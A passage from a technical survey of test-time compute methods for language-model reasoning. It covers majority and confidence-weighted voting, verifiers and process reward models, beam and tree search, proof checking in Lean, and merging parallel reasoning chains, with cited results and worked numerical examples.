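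L depends on the right answer, so we can only measure it on questions whose answers we know, and the result may not carry over to others. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it for three models that read charts. They drew the same data in eight styles to get different samples, and a program supplied the exact answer. When the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Those thresholds are still not safe, because about half of the wrong cases had an L below the median.

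Small samples also exaggerate agreement, because the winning answer wins partly by chance. If four answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the winner's average share of the vote is 0.54 with eight votes and 0.67 with two.

Agreement can become less informative if developers train for it. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own consensus answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that agreement is a useful sign of correctness because errors are usually scattered, and that this training concentrates them. Other researchers had reported gains from similar training on natural images, so the effect probably depends on how often the consensus is right before training.

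### Weighting votes by confidence

If a model could identify its good traces, giving them more weight might let a correct minority win. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this, called CISC. After each trace, the model rates its answer as 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), and the probability it assigns to "1" is its confidence c. Each trace's vote is proportional to exp(c/T), and the answer with the largest total wins.

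Developers tune T on held-out questions. Suppose three traces answer 12, each with a confidence of 0.6, and two answer 9, each with a confidence of 0.9. At T = 1, the totals are 5.5 for 12 and 4.9 for 9, so the majority wins. At T = 0.5, they are 10.0 and 12.1, so the minority wins. A very large T gives a plain vote, and a T near zero picks the answer from the most confident trace.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models without reasoning training on four large question sets. On average, CISC with ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer samples. When both methods used ten samples, CISC's accuracy was 1.1% higher in relative terms, which would raise a score of 70% to about 70.8%. The reduction in samples looks large mainly because a plain vote improves so slowly after the first ten that it needs many more to match even a small gain in accuracy.

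To be useful for weighting votes, a confidence score must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, and reports those rates as its confidence whatever it answers. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for voting, because all the votes on a question get the same weight. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the method that CISC uses gave the right one higher confidence 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the four methods tested, asking the model to state its confidence outright as 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, but it reached only 52.2% on this comparison and helped the vote least.

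Bahuguna found the same gap with another measure, the model's preference for the option it chose over the next best one when it answered. Across all of GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat more likely to have a strong preference when its answer was right, but among answers to the same question, there was no clear difference between right and wrong ones. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next. This makes sense because once a trace has argued for an option, the final token mostly repeats that choice.

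Althoubi ran the broadest study of weighted voting, comparing six confidence signals and one combination of them with a plain vote of eight chains. Eight models and five tests gave 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. In Qwen3-8B, one of the signals, a high probability for the answer tokens, was associated with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

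Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. This suggests a real but tiny benefit, though the tests had little power to detect one because the five question sets have only 83 to 500 problems each. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions, enough to detect a gain of around 1%. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Weighting may reduce the number of samples needed, but there is no good evidence that it often lets a correct minority answer win.

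Neither study covers every use of confidence. DeepConf, another method from 2025, discards the lowest-confidence traces before the vote. Althoubi did not test this kind of filtering, so the negative result doesn't apply directly to DeepConf.

### Where voting still pays

Voting helps most when a model often makes mistakes but rarely makes the same one. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy decoding with a plain vote over 50 samples for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model.

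| Test | Greedy | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6% | 92.1% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 38.0% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| ROCStories (story completion) | 65.2% | 65.3% |

The gains from voting range from 25.5 points to almost nothing, and a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Before voting, the model got about a third of the number puzzles and about a third of the story questions wrong. Voting fixed most of the errors on the puzzles but hardly any on the story questions.

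Changing how often a model gives each answer can raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach. Dufour and colleagues made 1,000 variants of the same model, each with its own fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They kept the 50 variants that did best on a small set of problems with known answers and took a vote among those. This raised the score on MATH-500 to 81.3%, 3.6 points above the plain vote. The method needs labelled examples and a search that takes a lot of compute, but it shows that a plain vote doesn't always reach the best accuracy a model can achieve.

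Voting can add fewer percentage points to a strong model's accuracy, but it may still remove a large share of its errors. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo considers this gain too small for about fifteen times the tokens. But the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which could justify the extra tokens where mistakes have serious consequences, and three samples were enough for most of that reduction. However, a second model call chose the final answer by reading the traces, so this wasn't a pure test of voting.

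Much of the sampling is unnecessary because many votes are decided early. Li and Long had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stop sampling on GSM8K as soon as one answer was three votes ahead, with a limit of nine samples. This matched the accuracy of a vote of 17 with 21% of the tokens. They also tried using a few initial samples to estimate the margin, then using the rest on problems with close votes. With an average of about eight samples per problem, this method made 42 errors, compared with 44 for a fixed vote of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. With a target of five samples, it did worse than a fixed vote of five because estimating the margins took most of the samples.

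## Verifiers and search over partial chains

A vote can't select a right answer that the model gives less often than some wrong one. A verifier (any separate check or scoring model) may be able to, because it scores each chain on its contents, not on how many chains agree. It can also score an unfinished chain, so a program can abandon one that starts badly before it reaches an answer.

### Right answers that go unselected

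In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 traces for each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing which was right: a plain majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

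Coverage this high is partly luck, because a model that answers 10,000 times will sometimes guess the right number. Pythia-160M, a small model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples. One GSM8K problem in the study has a wrong reference answer, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct still matched at least three times.

Most of the correct answers probably came with valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K traces whose answers matched the reference, and more than 90% followed valid steps. They call these traces faithful, but they checked only whether the steps were valid, not whether the steps led the model to its answer. A good enough verifier would therefore often have had valid reasoning to detect, at least on these easier problems.

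### Scoring the answer or the steps

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier for GSM8K in 2021. Their method had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to write solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. On a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest predicted chance of being right.

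A scoring model trained this way is called an outcome reward model, and the last step is called best-of-n selection. The method raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. A small verifier worked well with a large solution-writing model, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

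Labels based on the final answer count a solution as good even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model avoids this by scoring each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes a model trained on 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, which people labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. For example, five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, and lowering one of them to 0.30 lowers the score to 0.28. The product also penalises length, since 20 steps at 0.98 give only 0.67.

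When this model chose from many samples, GPT-4 solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. Step scoring beat both outcome scoring and voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. On 234 newer exam questions in maths and science, with 100 samples each, step scoring got 72.9% right, outcome scoring 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

The two large scoring models had different training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of labelling steps. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, and step labels still worked best. Outcome labels from the large process model, which could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, worked better than outcome labels from checking the final answer.

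### Why selection can reward a verifier's mistakes

Every imperfect verifier gives some wrong solutions high scores, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of these. In tests by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K and avoids the fall by using a pessimistic score.

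Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. Suppose a verifier's scores for right solutions follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and its scores for wrong ones have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

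With few samples, the means matter most. With many, the spreads do, because they are multiplied by a factor that keeps growing. If right solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best right solution and the best wrong one tie at about

n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

For example, suppose right solutions score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right solutions and 1.3 for wrong ones. Then n* is about 260, and beyond that the highest-scoring solution is increasingly likely to be wrong. If the average difference were only half a point, n* would be about 4. The formula ignores how common right solutions are, so it gives only a rough estimate.

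Yano and colleagues scored the samples from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models. Right solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, and in some cases accuracy did fall as the number of samples grew. They also built a rule that fits two normal curves to the scores and stops sampling when the formula predicts that more samples would lower accuracy. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule raised accuracy where sampling had become harmful, and it used fewer samples. But it assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the right solutions, so it can't help when the verifier scores a wrong answer higher on average.

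### When a check should overrule the vote

The number of votes is itself evidence, so a verifier has to be reliable enough to outweigh it. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, state the condition. Let the odds of an answer be p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer with that many votes is right. A check should overturn the majority in favour of a minority answer only if

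P(check gives this result | answer right) / P(check gives this result | answer wrong) > odds of majority answer / odds of minority answer

Suppose four samples split three to one, and that such majority answers are right 70% of the time and such minority answers 15%. The odds of being right are then 2.33 for the majority answer and 0.18 for the minority answer. For a passing result from the verifier to raise the minority answer's odds to 2.33, a pass has to be about 13 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one.

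Agrawal and colleagues tested this with four samples from small open models on 2,918 problems, some of which they altered so that the obvious method failed. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, which contains questions from India's engineering entrance exam. When the four samples disagreed, a checker compared the answers without seeing the vote counts. In the structured version, it had to quote the facts each solution relied on and check the conditions for its method. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a vote.

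| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice among the four samples | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Stronger model, free-form judgement | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Stronger model, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Same model checking itself, structured check | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The stronger model recovered most of the gap when it could judge freely, while self-checking gave worse results than a vote. The models approved their own solutions far more often than the stronger checker did, so their approval was weak evidence that a solution was correct. The result doesn't show that checking is easier than solving, since the stronger model may have done well simply because it could solve the problems. Someone with access to that model could also ask it for the answer directly.

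### Searching over unfinished chains

Best-of-n selection uses tokens to finish every chain, including those that failed at the first step. A search program instead builds a tree in which each node is a prefix. It asks the model for several possible next steps, scores the longer prefixes, and decides which to extend, drop or return to later. The early pruning that Liao and colleagues tested is a simple version with one round of scoring. The restarts by Chen and colleagues return to an earlier point in a single chain.

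Beam search, which can use token probabilities as its score, can use a verifier's score instead. A common version works like this:

1. Sample N possible first steps.
2. Score each resulting prefix.
3. Keep the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each remaining prefix, which gives N prefixes again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chains are finished, then choose among their answers.

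With N = 16 and M = 4, the program keeps four prefixes in each round and extends each in four ways. It can't return to a prefix it has dropped.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree, so it can return to a neglected branch. It repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, choosing a branch by the formula below, until reaching the edge of the explored tree.
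2. Expansion: sample one or more next steps from there.
3. Rollout: let the model finish the chain from a new step, and score the result.
4. Backing up: use that score to update the average of every prefix along the path.

The usual selection rule takes the branch i with the highest value of

Qᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the branch's average score so far, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose a parent has had 20 visits. Branch A has an average of 0.6 from 15 visits, and branch B has an average of 0.4 from 5. With c = 1, the values are 1.05 for A and 1.17 for B, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. With c = 0.5, the values are 0.82 for A and 0.79 for B, so the search chooses A.

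Both methods need a score that estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes this from judging whether the steps so far are correct, which is what the human labellers did for Lightman and colleagues.

### A worked example: Game of 24

In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test a search in which the same language model proposes and scores the steps. Such a search can go as follows with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13.

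1. The model proposes first moves, including 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. For each move, the program asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, with the possible replies "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
3. For 10, 13 and 13, the model might try 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and reply "impossible". No combination of these numbers makes 24, so this is right.
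4. The program keeps the five moves with the best ratings, and 4 + 9 drops out.
5. From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

The move 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, so a verifier that only looked for errors would approve it. But its potential is zero, because no later steps can reach a correct answer from it. About 60% of GPT-4's single chains had already failed after the first step, either in this way or through an invalid move.

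Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain | 4% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one prefix | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five prefixes | 74% |

The vote is a weak comparison because a simple program can check any proposed solution. With that check, the 100 chains would have solved 49% of the puzzles. Tree search still did better, but according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 nodes per puzzle and used four model calls for each, or roughly 280 short calls. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) puts tree search's advantage over parallel sampling at nearly a factor of four for the same budget.

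These scores are now mainly of historical interest. On Countdown, the same kind of puzzle with a varying target, the small model tested by Dufour and colleagues solved most problems with a single trace. By early 2025, the best reasoning models could already solve most ZebraLogic grids, and today's leading models are much stronger.

A reasoning model can also do the search inside its trace. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) count 1,152 possible paths for a four-number Countdown puzzle (24 first moves × 12 second moves × 4 third moves). Written as a tree, these paths take fewer than 1,500 lines of arithmetic, so the whole search could fit into one long trace.

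### How difficulty changes the best method

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared ways of using a fixed amount of compute on 500 MATH problems. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They trained their step scorer on continuations sampled after each step, so it estimated how likely a partial solution was to lead to a correct answer, not only whether its steps were valid.

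With small budgets, beam search beat best-of-n selection. With large ones it often did worse, and the reason became clear when they separated the levels:

- On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. The scorer was probably right about most of these solutions already, so searching harder mainly found its mistakes. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.
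- On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n selection, since it could steer the model towards solutions that it rarely reached by itself.
- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

They also tried a version that looked a few steps ahead before scoring each prefix, a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search. It generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget.

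Snell and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to revise its earlier answers. On easy questions, it did best when it used the whole budget for successive revisions, probably because its first attempt was usually close. On harder questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the program had to use a vote or a verifier to choose among the answers instead of taking the last one.

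Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-n selection with a quarter of the compute, for example with 16 samples instead of 64. This comparison leaves out the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget of 256. The full procedure therefore did not achieve this saving, but the result shows how much compute could be saved if difficulty could be estimated with few samples.

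### Search against plain sampling since 2025

Later tests give little support for search guided by step scores on ordinary maths problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested several methods on 23 sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a matching process reward model. Best-of-8 selection got 72.7% right on average, against 71.9% for beam search, 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search and 71.4% for a vote of eight. At least one of eight samples was right on 79.8% of problems. Best-of-8 selection did not differ significantly from either search, but the searches generated many more tokens, so a comparison at equal compute would have favoured best-of-8 selection.

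Cinquin and colleagues blame the step scores. The scores' correlation with answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a chain and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even perfect scores would show some decline, because early prefixes leave the outcome more open. The 0.5 near the end is more worrying, because the outcome is almost settled by then and good scores should have a correlation much closer to 1.

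Search also works badly when its branches hardly differ, because several branches that make the same assumption are little better than one, however well the program scores them. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) compared the text of parallel branches in beam search on a set of general-knowledge questions. Most had a similarity above 0.95, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K also tended to collapse into near-identical branches.

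More compute doesn't reliably help either. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), wider beams sharply reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and didn't help GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero got worse with large budgets on GSM8K and Game of 24. The paper's remedy includes sequential halving, which divides the budget into rounds and drops the weaker half of the options after each round.

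Very small budgets cause a different problem, which is that a search can run out of tokens before producing a usable answer. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) warns of this for Monte Carlo tree search, which needs many samples before its averages are useful. A search can allow for this by planning around the tokens it has left. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), a search that did this solved 66.2% of the hardest MATH-500 problems with 10,000 tokens and 71.1% with 30,000, while beam search solved 32.8% and 59.7%. Beam search sampled 50 next steps in each round, so with the smaller budget it may often have stopped before finishing a solution. Comparing two searches also doesn't show whether either beats plain sampling.

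*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. Extending and refining a few chains can help even with weak step scores if a model's samples vary little, but if they vary a lot, sampling more chains is better unless the step scores are strong. This fits the good results on Game of 24, where the model can often identify when the three remaining numbers can't lead to 24, an easier judgment than most prefixes in a competition problem require.

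### Training a model to do the searching

Developers can also train a model to search by itself, either in one long trace or in a tree. Qin and colleagues compared a long trace with parallel sampling at equal compute on Countdown and Sudoku. For each game, they trained one small model on full search traces, including the dead ends, and had it search within a single trace. They trained another on correct solutions only and sampled many independent attempts from it. The second model succeeded if any attempt solved the puzzle, as if a perfect verifier had chosen among them.

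Parallel attempts worked better than one long search trace on Countdown, but worse on Sudoku. The search models for both games imitated a program that explores one branch to its end before trying the next. This program solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, so the quality of the examples may explain much of the difference. On Countdown, the search model made mistakes similar to the program's, while the model that made parallel attempts found more efficient solutions. A long trace also takes more compute per token, because each new token draws on everything before it.

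Reinforcement learning improved the search models at every budget, apparently by letting them find strategies that were not in their examples. The models trained on solutions alone became better at single attempts but gained less from making many attempts. These networks had only 17 and 38 million parameters and played one game each, so the result helps explain the trade-off but is weak evidence about which method suits a large reasoning model.

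Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, trained Llama-3-8B to generate a tree of reasoning steps directly. At each node, the model lists several next steps and marks each as worth extending, a dead end or a solution. The program then continues each promising branch in a separate context containing the steps that led to it and the alternatives listed before it at the same point, but no text from unrelated branches. A failed branch therefore can't keep influencing the others, as failed branches seemed to do in the single traces that Feng and colleagues edited.

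| Task | One chain | Whole search in one trace | Tree of Thoughts | Trained to generate trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Grid navigation, 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 42.7% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The Tree of Thoughts scores count a problem as solved if any of the first 100 endings is right, which makes the results on the first two tasks more impressive. The model also coped with larger grids, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 ones. But the rules of these puzzles define every legal move, so a program can generate complete search trees for them. GSM8K has no such rules, so another model had to generate the alternative branches for training, and the advantage almost disappeared on that task.

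Explicit search can still be worthwhile on puzzles with clear moves and recognisable dead ends. But these studies give no good evidence that it beats plain sampling at equal compute for strong reasoning models on open-ended maths problems.

### What a proof checker settles

Some tasks have a verifier that is almost never wrong. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and a small trusted program accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the rules. This removes the problem of selecting the right answer, because if one of 10,000 attempted proofs is valid, the checker will identify it even if the other 9,999 agree on something else. On problems stated in Lean, Brown and colleagues could therefore treat coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, as accuracy. In their 2024 results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of these problems with many samples than GPT-4o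 did with a single attempt.

Other automatic checks are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in a popular software-repair benchmark had tests that could give different results for the same code. Of the 122 problems they could examine in a set of programming-contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

Lean doesn't make a proof easier to find. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. Lean can reject an illegal step at once, but a legal step may still be useless, like 4 + 9 = 13. The search therefore still needs an estimate of which partial proofs are promising, and that estimate can be as unreliable as any other step score.

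The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the original question. If the model mistranslates a claim from ordinary language, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different, easier statement. A person or another verifier still has to compare the two statements.

A proof that Lean accepts is an excellent reason to believe the formal statement, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof. The model could have worked it out step by step, recalled it from its training data, copied it from a hint or produced it once among thousands of failures. Lean would accept the same file in every case, because it checks only the proof. If the model also explains how it found the proof, that explanation could be false even though every line of the proof is correct.

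## Parallel chains that are read and merged

A vote uses only the final answer of each chain, so it can't combine the right equation from one chain with the right value to put into it from another. Some newer methods have a model read several chains and write an answer based on them. Information can pass between the chains while they are running, or the chains can stay separate until a final merging step.

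### Notes passed between running chains

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, the source of one of the experiments with failed prefixes, also proposes a remedy. Several chains work on the same problem at once. Every few thousand tokens, they do the following:

1. Each chain pauses and summarises its approach and results so far, in at most 256 tokens.
2. A program selects a few summaries from other chains, usually two or four, and adds them to the chain's text.
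3. The chain continues and can compare its own work with theirs.

The program can select the summaries most similar to the chain's own, the least similar, or half from each group. It measures similarity by how many single-character edits would turn one summary into the other. With four summaries, QwQ-32B averaged 71.0% on four tests using either the most similar or the mixture, 72.0% using the least similar, and 71.8% using a random selection, so the choice of rule made little difference.

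In the prefix experiment, a 14B model had lost 19.88 points when it continued from a failed beginning. With notes from other chains, it lost 7.81 points. When the models started from scratch, the notes raised average accuracy on three maths tests and GPQA Diamond by 6.5 points for a 7B model, 6.1 for the 14B model and 4.6 for QwQ-32B.

These gains are for a chain that has read other chains, measured against one that worked alone. The other chains use compute too, so a vote among independent chains is a fairer comparison. The table shows average accuracy on the three maths tests for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, with 32 chains per question.

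| Model | One chain, alone | One chain, with notes | Vote, alone | Vote, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

A plain vote beat a single chain with notes for all three models, and adding notes changed voting accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. One of the tests has ten questions, each worth 3.3 points of this average, so those changes could easily be due to chance. Much of the gain on maths may come from single chains switching to an answer that the vote would have chosen anyway. The notes helped more on GPQA Diamond, where they raised voting accuracy by 2.5 to 10.1 points. Those questions require scientific facts as well as reasoning, and one chain may include a fact that another lacks.

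Small models sometimes wrote poor notes, such as a summary that hit the 256-token limit before reaching its result. Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the three models on solutions to older AIME problems written with this method. Voting accuracy rose to 45.6%, 65.6% and 71.1%, compared with 41.1%, 57.8% and 68.9% after fine-tuning on solutions written without notes. This suggests that exchanging notes can improve voting accuracy once a model has been trained to do it.

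Notes had less effect late in a chain. QwQ-32B changed course after reading them in 13% of cases at 4,000 tokens, 18% at 8,000 and only 6% at 24,000. We would expect this if answers often settle well before a chain ends. The 14B model did best with four notes and worse with more.

### One pass that reads every chain

ParaThinker, a system by Wen and colleagues, starts each chain with a different learned token, which is meant to steer it towards a different approach. No chain can draw on the others while it runs. When the first chain finishes, the program stops them all, and the model writes its answer while attending to the full text of every chain.

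Researchers trained 1.5B and 7B models to read and merge parallel chains, and tested them on four sets of maths problems. With eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens each, average accuracy was 12.3 points above the best single-chain result for the smaller model and 7.5 points above it for the larger one. Single chains did worse even when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, as many as the eight chains combined.

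The advantage over voting was smaller, averaging 4.3 points for the 1.5B model and 2.0 for the 7B model across two, four and eight chains. It shrank as the number of chains grew.

| Chains | 1.5B, vote | 1.5B, merged | 7B, vote | 7B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.3% | 54.9% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 59.9% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| 8 | 60.4% | 63.2% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

When two chains disagree, a vote can only pick one at random, so voting with two chains does no better than a single chain. Merging had its largest lead over voting with two chains, and with eight chains the 7B model gained almost nothing from merging.

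Merging and voting can also be combined. On AIME 2024, a plain vote over 16 chains from the original 1.5B model scored 47.8%. Merging 16 chains in groups of four and then voting among the four results scored 53.0%.

These models needed training to merge chains. When Wen and colleagues gave the original 1.5B model the text of eight chains, its average accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 49.2% for a single chain. They attribute the drop to the length of the combined text. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the 7B model was given only two chains, its accuracy on MATH-500, the easiest of the four tests, fell from 91.2% to 63.8%.

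### Learning when to branch

Both of these systems start all their chains at the beginning. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose when to branch. To branch, it writes a special marker, pauses its main chain and makes several separate attempts at the next part. It then summarises them and continues.

The model first needed examples of this format. With simple prompting, a stronger model could write valid ones for 83.7% of GSM8K problems but for none of the problems in a harder set. Zheng and colleagues therefore taught the format on GSM8K, then used reinforcement learning on harder problems, rewarding only correct answers. Average accuracy on four maths tests reached 48.9%, compared with 45.1% for reinforcement learning without branching. This compares branching with a single chain, so it doesn't show whether branching beats a vote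 among separate chains that use the same total compute.

As training went on, the model started its branches later in the trace and went from using them to look for a solution to using them to check one it had already found. Zheng and colleagues suggest that early exploration became a risk once the model's main line of reasoning was usually right. This limits how much branching can help after a bad start, because a branch that begins once the model has an answer checks that answer instead of attempting the problem afresh.

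Rewarding the model for branching did not help much. In one version, a reward that required branching raised the share of responses that branched to 80% but cut accuracy on one competition test from 69.7% to 59.4%.

### What a reader can do that a vote can't

A reader can combine partial results. In an example from Luo and colleagues, four points on a given hyperbola form a rhombus ABCD, and the question asks for the greatest number that is below BD² for every such rhombus. The answer is 480. One chain, continuing from a failed beginning, had derived

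BD² = (80 + 96b²) / (1 − b²), with b between 5/6 and 1

and noted that BD² is smallest as b approaches 5/6. It then read notes from four other chains, one of which gave 480, and adopted that answer. When the model continued alone from the same beginning, it answered 80.

The researchers label this chain's own summary incorrect, but putting b = 5/6 into its formula gives 480. The note only had to supply a missing last step, not correct a wrong approach. In the printed trace, the model accepts 480 without doing the calculation, so it might have accepted a wrong number too.

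ParaThinker can also merge unfinished chains. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model scored 48.1% when all eight chains were stopped as soon as the first one finished, compared with 42.5% when all of them could finish. Wen and colleagues think stopping early works because no chain is long enough to dominate the others. Another possibility is that the model relies on the one finished chain, and chains that finish early are more likely to be right.

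A model that reads the chains may be most useful for open-ended tasks, such as proofs and longer pieces of writing, because it can merge answers that a program can't match to count votes. However, Wen and colleagues tested only maths problems with short answers and left open-ended tasks for later work.

A model that reads the chains can also choose one chain's answer over the majority's if that chain has the better argument. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, compared several ways of using four chains from a trained 8B model on six sets of maths problems. Voting gave the right answer on 36.6% of problems, and at least one of the four chains was right on 47.2%. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, read all four chains and scored 48.8%.

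The reader scored above 47.2%, the most it could have scored by only choosing among the four answers, so it must have solved some problems that all the chains got wrong. It may have combined partial results from the chains or solved those problems by itself. Testing the reader without any chains would help to show which. A weak reader could also do worse than a vote, as the self-checking models did in the tests by Agrawal and colleagues.

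Some methods save compute by dropping chains before they finish. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) forces a trial answer from every chain at regular intervals, drops chains that keep disagreeing with the majority, and stops once the majority is stable. This saved up to about a quarter of the tokens, with accuracy similar to that of a full vote. On average, the eventual majority answer first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest chain. But if the majority is wrong, the method may drop the only chain with the correct answer before anyone can read it.

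### Chains that repeat one another

A reader learns little from a chain that repeats what it has already read. Guo and colleagues express this with a standard identity from information theory:

I(P₁ … P_N ; Y | Q) = Σ I(Pᵢ ; Y | P₁ … Pᵢ₋₁, Q)

Q is the question, Y is the correct answer and Pᵢ is the i-th chain. Each term on the right is how much chain i reduces uncertainty about the answer, given the chains before it. If later chains repeat earlier ones, their terms approach zero, which Guo and colleagues call saturation. They treat the correct answer as fixed by the question. Strictly, that would make every term zero, so the formula makes more sense as a measure of uncertainty for a reader who doesn't yet know the answer.

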